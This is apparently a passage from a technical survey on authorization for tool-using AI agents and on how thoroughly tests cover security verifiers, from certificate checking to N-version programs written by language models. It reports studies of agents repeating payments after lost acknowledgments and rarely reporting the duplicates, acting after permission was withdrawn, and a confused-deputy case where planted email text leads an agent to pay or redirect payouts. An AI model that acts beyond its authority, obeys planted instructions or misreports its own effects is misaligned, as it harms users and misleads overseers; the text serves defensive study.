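A list of used tokens does not prevent the double payment, because the second token is new. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. They tested three families of language models on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain result and three repetitions. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again. The share was 58% when the acknowledgment went missing and 24% after a delegation or restart. A system that tracked only token identifiers rejected every used token, but it issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeat requests.

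Their remedy, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's decision. It represents an authorization as (σ, *e*, *b*), where σ identifies the exact action, *e* is the user's confirmation and *b* is the number of times the action may happen. A ledger that survives restarts keeps one record for each pair of σ and *e*, so a repeated request returns the existing record and grants nothing new. The design aims to guarantee

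*N*(effects) ≤ *N*(admitted) ≤ *N*(issued) ≤ *b*

where the three counts are the times the action happened, the times the system let it start, and the permissions the system made available. The ledger can bound the number issued and the number admitted by itself. Bounding the effects also takes cooperation from the payment service, which must recognize a repeated request by a fixed identifier, called an idempotency key, and return the earlier result instead of paying again.

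To test this, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. They found no duplicate payments when the service honored the key, but found some with a control service that ignored it. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records performed as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from keeping lasting records rather than from the token's format.

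The ledger must also detect when two requests are for the same action. In a separate test, 13.9% of equivalent requests initially passed as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%.

A more capable model prevents only some duplicate actions. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), leading models check what happened to the first request before they retry, if a lookup can show it. If that request is still in transit, the lookup shows nothing, and more reasoning doesn't help. Agents also rarely report the duplicates they cause, so a tester cannot rely on the agent's own account.

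Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) built a test around this difficulty in *Permission to Retry*. Each case is a history of events, such as an approval, a refund request, a lost reply, a withdrawn permission and a restart. The service that receives the refund request keeps a ledger of what it actually did, which the checker can read but the application under test cannot. They combined 14 event sequences with three kinds of service and four recovery policies, and ran each combination on two widely used workflow systems, for 336 histories in all. The two systems gave identical results, so the table shows the 42 histories per policy on either one.

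| What the application does after an interruption | Histories passed | Successes reported | Successes confirmed | Left as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again under the old permission | 30 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Rechecks permission, then sends again | 36 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Sends again with the same idempotency key | 31 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
| Looks up the earlier request and never resends | 42 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

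The first policy reported 27 successes, but 12 of them were duplicate refunds. A test that relied on the application's reports would have ranked it above the policy that made no mistakes. In six histories (last column), nobody could yet tell whether the refund had happened, and the correct response was to record the outcome as unknown and keep the money reserved. If the test had allowed only accept or reject, neither answer would have been correct for these six.

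The study is small. It uses one artificial refund and no language model, and the same team wrote the policies, the simulated service and the checker.

### Permission withdrawn after the check

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an example in which an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes its only approval. The files and the destination have not changed, so a check that compares their versions still passes, and the release goes out without permission. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval outlived a change in the facts it depended on, such as a rewritten script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the product ran something the approval did not cover.

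Santos-Grueiro tested the obvious repair, checking the approval again just before acting, with separate approval and ticket services, using five language models and 300 runs. Rechecking caught approvals that the owner had withdrawn before the recheck, but missed every one withdrawn after it. Only one of the five defenses prevented the ticket from changing in those later cases. It required a reservation from the approval service before the ticket could change, and the service refused to issue one because the owner had already withdrawn the approval.

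A reservation names the exact action, works once and soon expires. The ticket service uses it up and makes its own write in a single atomic step. An unused reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the user changes their mind. A shorter lifetime limits this problem but makes more legitimate actions fail. None of the 300 runs tested what happens when a user withdraws approval after the approval service has issued a reservation.

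A service that holds both the approval and the record doesn't need a reservation, because it can check the authority and make the change in one atomic step. In a separate test on three such systems, this method stopped every unauthorized change, including those that lost their authority after passing an earlier check.

An approval can also go stale without anyone revoking it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which one session waited for approval to write a file while another session saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, it was still valid, and the session could overwrite the newer version.

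Checking each fact separately creates a subtler problem. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket and is still in force, while approval 4 covers version 8, the current one, but the owner has revoked it. A verifier that asks whether some approval is in force, and then whether some approval covers the current version, gets "yes" both times. Yet no approval meets both conditions. If *J* stands for an approval and *s* for a condition, the verifier should establish

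∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* satisfies *s*

but has established only

∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *s*.

A test that presents one approval at a time cannot expose this error, because the two formulas give the same result for a single approval. So far the error has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

Scoring by the final result also hides unauthorized actions. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, and withdrew it just before the first change to a customer's record. Without protection, the five models made unauthorized changes in 13 of 15 runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 full credit because it compares only the final state of the shop's database, which is the same whether or not the agent still had permission.

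Before writing a revocation test, the tester must know when authorization has to be valid. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists three options: when a task starts, each time the agent reads data, or before it returns results. It treats the choice as partly a matter of governance. Marla and Bhatnagar likewise do not count a request as a violation if it was sent before revocation but takes effect afterwards, since no one had promised to recall it.

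### A revocation that stops halfway

The user's withdrawal may also take time to reach the software that enforces it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages and tests it with eight gateways that check agents' tool calls. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its four.

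| Stage | What has happened | Reached on the side with the cut link? |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The message is in the queue | Yes |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | Yes |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | Yes |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse calls | No |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during the test period | No |

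Despite the revocation, 112 of 225 calls (49.78%) went through, and each created a file or a database record. An administrator who saw only the first four stages would have concluded that the revocation had worked. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The cut-off gateways handled 112 of the calls, so the share reflects the layout and does not indicate how often such failures happen in practice. With the link intact, no calls went through.

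The researchers then let a live agent choose its own actions on ten tasks, each run twice. With working revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways denied them all. With the link cut, it made 344 further calls. The gateways allowed them all, and they caused 145 changes to files or databases.

Records of the first four stages, up to C3, cannot show whether every gateway obeyed a revocation. Liu and colleagues prove this by describing two runs with identical records up to C3, one in which every gateway obeys and one in which a gateway does not. Any program that sees only those records must give the same answer for both. In eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, a rule that treated C3 as completion was wrong seven times. A rule that waited for C4 was wrong five times, including when a forbidden action had already happened. The full check made no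 errors, though the team had designed both the cases and the check. Its verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls during a fixed period.

### The confused deputy

In the remaining failure, which requires neither a false description nor a delay, someone with less authority induces a program with real authority to act on their behalf. Such a program is called a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can establish which agent called it, but not that the request came from a stranger's email.

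Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, blames a confusion between two controls. A capability gate decides which tools an agent can use. Per-call authorization decides whether a specific call, with its amount and account, is permitted. A support agent may rightly have a refund tool and still issue a refund it shouldn't. Checking the format does not help, since a stranger's account number is as well formed as the merchant's.

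Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three had capability gates, but none checked the values in each call against a policy by default. They leave that check to the developer, so products built with them may still include it.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code ran a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list of approved accounts. The list has to come from outside the model, because otherwise the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too.

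ScopeGate correctly denied 48 prepared calls and 29 more from a language model that saw the reason for each denial and tried again. In a separate check, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared calls had exposed a false accept in an earlier version, which compared the amount with the limit without first checking that the amount was a finite number. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the tests, and says the results apply only to those tests.

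A list of approved accounts stops payments to strangers, but not an unwanted payment to an approved shop. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, acknowledges this limit in an earlier gateway, which ties each tool call to the user's latest signed message. If planted text steers an agent working for the account's owner, the call carries the owner's authority, and only limits on values and frequency can still block it. Several permitted calls can also combine to produce a result nobody wanted. Tighter limits catch more of these cases but reject more legitimate actions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven harmful calls and also one genuine payment to a new recipient.

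Certificate tests pair each input with one correct answer, but in authorization tests the correct answer for the same input can depend on who requested the action. A $75 payment to an approved shop is correct if the user asked for it and wrong if the instruction came from an email, yet the verifier may receive identical bytes in both cases. The tester therefore has to record what the user requested, let the agent read the planted text, follow the task through every agent and tool, and compare the resulting payments with the request. Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration starts from a fixed harmful call and checks whether the merchant's account changed, so it tests the gate but not how a read-only request turned into a payment.

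## How test coverage of a verifier is measured

The number of tests in a suite doesn't reliably show how thoroughly it tests a verifier. Metere's 11 test vectors include at least one for each of eight checks, while eight million frankencerts never triggered the bug that made GnuTLS accept a certificate when checking it produced an error. Testers therefore use coverage measures, which give the share of a set of items that the tests reached. Each measure uses a different set, so the meaning of a 100% score depends on the measure.

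| What the measure counts | Meaning of 100% | A fault that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | Every line ran at least once | A check that nobody wrote |
| Branches | Every decision went both ways | "Below $200" in place of "at most $200", tested with $75 and $300 |
| Paths | Every route through the code ran | The same fault, if no test used exactly $200 |
| Rules | Some test bears on every written rule | Harm that no written rule forbids |
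| Pairs of conditions | Every pair of values occurred together | A fault that needs three conditions at once |
| Planted faults | The tests noticed every planted fault that any test could notice | A fault unlike the planted ones |

### Lines, branches and paths

Line coverage would probably have exposed Apple's 2014 bug, because a stray jump kept the lines that checked the signature from ever running. It could not have exposed the missing CA-bit check in Windows, because line coverage can't flag code that was never written.

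Nie and colleagues counted how many of OpenSSL's statements and branches ran when it processed each tool's certificates. These counts have no clear maximum to compare against, because much of OpenSSL's code has nothing to do with validating certificates.

| Certificates | Statements run | Branches run | Distinct differences among libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 from RFCcert, written from rules | 6,653 | 3,184 | 10 |
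| 10,000 frankencerts | 6,961 | 3,467 | 6 |
| 98 from NEZHA | 7,189 | 3,549 | 50 |
| 10,000 from transcert | 7,243 | 3,599 | 71 |

Transcert's certificates covered only 4% more statements than the frankencerts but revealed twelve times as many differences. RFCcert's certificates covered the fewest statements and still revealed more differences than the frankencerts. Another 20,000 frankencerts covered about 26 more statements but revealed no new differences. Nie and colleagues conclude that total coverage is a poor guide for making a set of certificates more varied.

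In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) built tests for 224 programming-contest problems and applied several measures to them. On average, the tests ran 96.7% of lines and 94.8% of branches. They covered 87.6% of conditions, the separate yes-or-no parts of a decision such as "in date and signed", and detected 86.1% of planted faults. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because some code cannot run on valid input and some planted faults have no effect a test can observe.

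Path coverage is much stricter than branch coverage, but testers can seldom calculate it as a percentage because the total number of paths is so large. Each added decision can double that number, and a loop over the certificates in a chain adds more paths with each certificate. *A Principled Approach Aiding the Development of a Compliant Internet PKI* (2017), a summary of the symbolic approach to certificates, lists this "path explosion" among the problems to solve. Symbolic execution can sometimes follow every path through a small piece of code and cover every input that takes each path, but only for the fields that the tester left unknown.

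### Rules of the standard

Transcert's certificates tested 120 (26%) of the 459 rules that Nie and colleagues took from RFC 5280. Unsuitable starting certificates caused only some of the misses. The test setup could not exercise 91 rules, for example because it could not load two related revocation lists at once. Another 54 required certificates that transcert's software could not build, such as one that names two different signature algorithms. Most of the last 29 were too vague to test or irrelevant to validation.

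RFCcert's certificates covered 86 rules, only 35 of which transcert also covered. The two tools together therefore reached 171 rules, or 37%.

Even a covered rule may be only partly tested. One rule's condition is that a certificate's CA bit is set and its key may sign other certificates. Nie and colleagues note that testing this condition fully takes at least four certificates, one for each combination of yes and no, yet under a simple count the rule could qualify as covered after one. The coverage score also depends on who drew up the list of rules. A perfect score against A2A's rules would not show whether the tests cover contexts shared between customers, because A2A has no rule on them.

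### Combinations of conditions

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. Go's 2025 bug, for example, occurred only if the certificate chain used policies and the caller accepted any key purpose. Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical, since a verifier with ten yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. But six tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two conditions. In this table, each letter is a condition, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

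| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 180 in all. Six tests cover all 180. Test 1 sets every condition to "no", which covers no–no for every pair. Each condition is "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so every pair is yes–yes in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers yes–no and no–yes.

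Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as the field's most commonly used type of test suite and gives an example where nine tests cover every pair of values for two settings with three values each and two settings with two values each.

The six tests do not cover every group of three. None of them sets A, F and J to "yes" together, so they would miss a fault that needs all three. The 2026 GnuTLS flaw with permitted and excluded names also needed at least three conditions.

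Covering arrays are better suited to features that can occur together in a valid credential than to defects. If every "yes" stood for a defect, such as a past expiry date or the wrong shop, tests 2 to 6 would contain six defects each. A verifier in which only the checks for A and J worked would reject all five, so the tests would not reveal that the other eight checks were missing.

The same idea can measure a test suite that wasn't designed as a covering array. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing* (Simos, Kleine and colleagues) defines coverage as the proportion of pairs (or larger groups) of variables for which every valid combination of values occurs, and examines an existing set of 7,489 tests this way. Under this strict definition, Test 1 in the table scores zero on its own. It includes 45 of the 180 settings, or 25%, but completes none of the 45 pairs.

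Kristoffer Kleine and Dimitris Simos applied combinatorial testing to certificates in *Coveringcerts*. According to SBA Research's *Paper accepted @ ICST 2017*, this work established protocol testing as a new use for the method. *X.509-Anvil*, a thesis project at Paderborn University, generates whole certificate chains from a model of fields, features and extensions. In both cases, the guarantee covers only what the tester put in the model.

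### Planted faults

Mutation testing, which Philipp used on the new proof checkers, also yields a score. The score is the number of mutants (faulty copies of a program or policy) that the test suite detects, divided by the number that some test could detect. Deciding which mutants some test could detect is often the hardest part.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in the configurations of ten multi-agent systems built with OpenAI's toolkit. Their 14 kinds of fault included deleting a handoff between agents and moving a forbidden tool to an agent's permitted list. They ran 1,084 of these faulty versions, called mutants, and repeated each test three times because language models' output varies. Under the structure criterion, a mutant counted as detected if the agents used different tools or handoffs; under the outcome criterion, if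 the result or the order of steps changed; and under the safety criterion, if a call that the original configuration forbade went through.

| Suite | Structure (983 detectable) | Outcome (1,010 detectable) | Safety (177 detectable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| One or two tasks per agent | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth of all tests | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
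| Full set of tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the safety criterion, the best ordinary suite detected 0.559 of the 177 mutants that could cause a forbidden call, or about 99 of the 1,084 mutants overall. Ordinary suites test agents on the tasks they are supposed to do. An agent that has gained a forbidden tool can still do those tasks, so the fault shows only if the agent happens to use the tool. The full set of tests includes a request for every forbidden combination of agent and tool. Its scores are perfect by construction, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge, because they counted a mutant as detectable only if a test in that set detected it.

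Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, altered records instead of programs. Their system checks each of an agent's self-generated subgoals against the task a person approved, and writes a chain of hash-linked receipts. A separately written checker of these receipts rejected all 2,692 altered versions, which covered 48 families of alterations such as dropped obligations, reordered steps and widened access to resources.

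That total overstates the evidence. Changing almost any field of a record breaks its hash, so even a checker that only compared hashes would reject the record. Zhu and Wang therefore recomputed the outer hashes after the change in 1,631 of the cases, and only these cases show that the checker examined the content. They also planted 13 single defects in their formal model of the rules, and each produced a counterexample. The same team chose the alterations and wrote the checker, so the perfect score does not cover alterations they did not think of.

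### What a million passing tests show

Random testing can estimate an upper limit on how often a verifier fails. Suppose the verifier gives the wrong answer on a fraction *p* of inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So if a million tests all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

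The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one credential in a trillion fools the verifier, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can present it every time. No frankencert could trigger the GnuTLS bug that needed a malformed certificate, so testing ten times as many would not have found it.

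The formula also requires independent tests, which rules out tools like transcert that build each certificate from earlier ones, and an oracle that recognises a wrong answer. Even where the formula applies, very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate, since showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion passing tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical test can establish the reliability needed for software on which lives depend. They add that developers cannot solve this problem by running several versions of a program and assuming that the versions fail independently.

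### When separately written programs share an error

Engineers once hoped for that independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Some also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and treating every agreement as correct. Testers who use differential testing make the same assumption whenever they ignore inputs on which all the verifiers agree.

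In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities separately wrote versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would explain, and on some inputs eight failed.

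Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a disciplined process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether failures coincided, and unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. One of the critics was on the team for a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent.

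The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in this argument, but they concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem. They did not claim that extra versions are useless, and in their experiment groups of three programs failed about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for single programs.

### Programs written by AI models

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. One of those 48 later failed 10,469 of the million main tests, about 1%. That is consistent with its passing the acceptance tests, since 200 passes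 only put the failure rate below about 1.5%.

At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Even when the programs came from different agents, 87 of 158 pairs of imperfect programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

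Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This gain is less general than it looks, because the one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes errors that only one program makes. The worst groups of three failed 419 times.

Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 models, many of them small. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average, so two programs that each fail 3 of 30 tests should share 0.3. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, where an attacker would look first. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Rewording the prompt had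 almost no effect.

Shared failures are harder to notice in verifiers than in these experiments. Knight and Leveson's programs produced 241 outputs per test, so two could fail on the same input and still disagree. A verifier that answers only accept or reject has one possible wrong answer for each input, so two such verifiers always agree when both are wrong.

Dozens of X.509 libraries exist, yet researchers found a step that none of them fully implemented. New agent credentials often have only two or three verifiers, sometimes written by the same person. Ghosh's two verifiers, for example, accepted the same 10 false messages. If a developer produces a second verifier by giving the same model the same specification, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Using a different model helps somewhat, but an ambiguous sentence in the specification can still cause errors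 in both verifiers.
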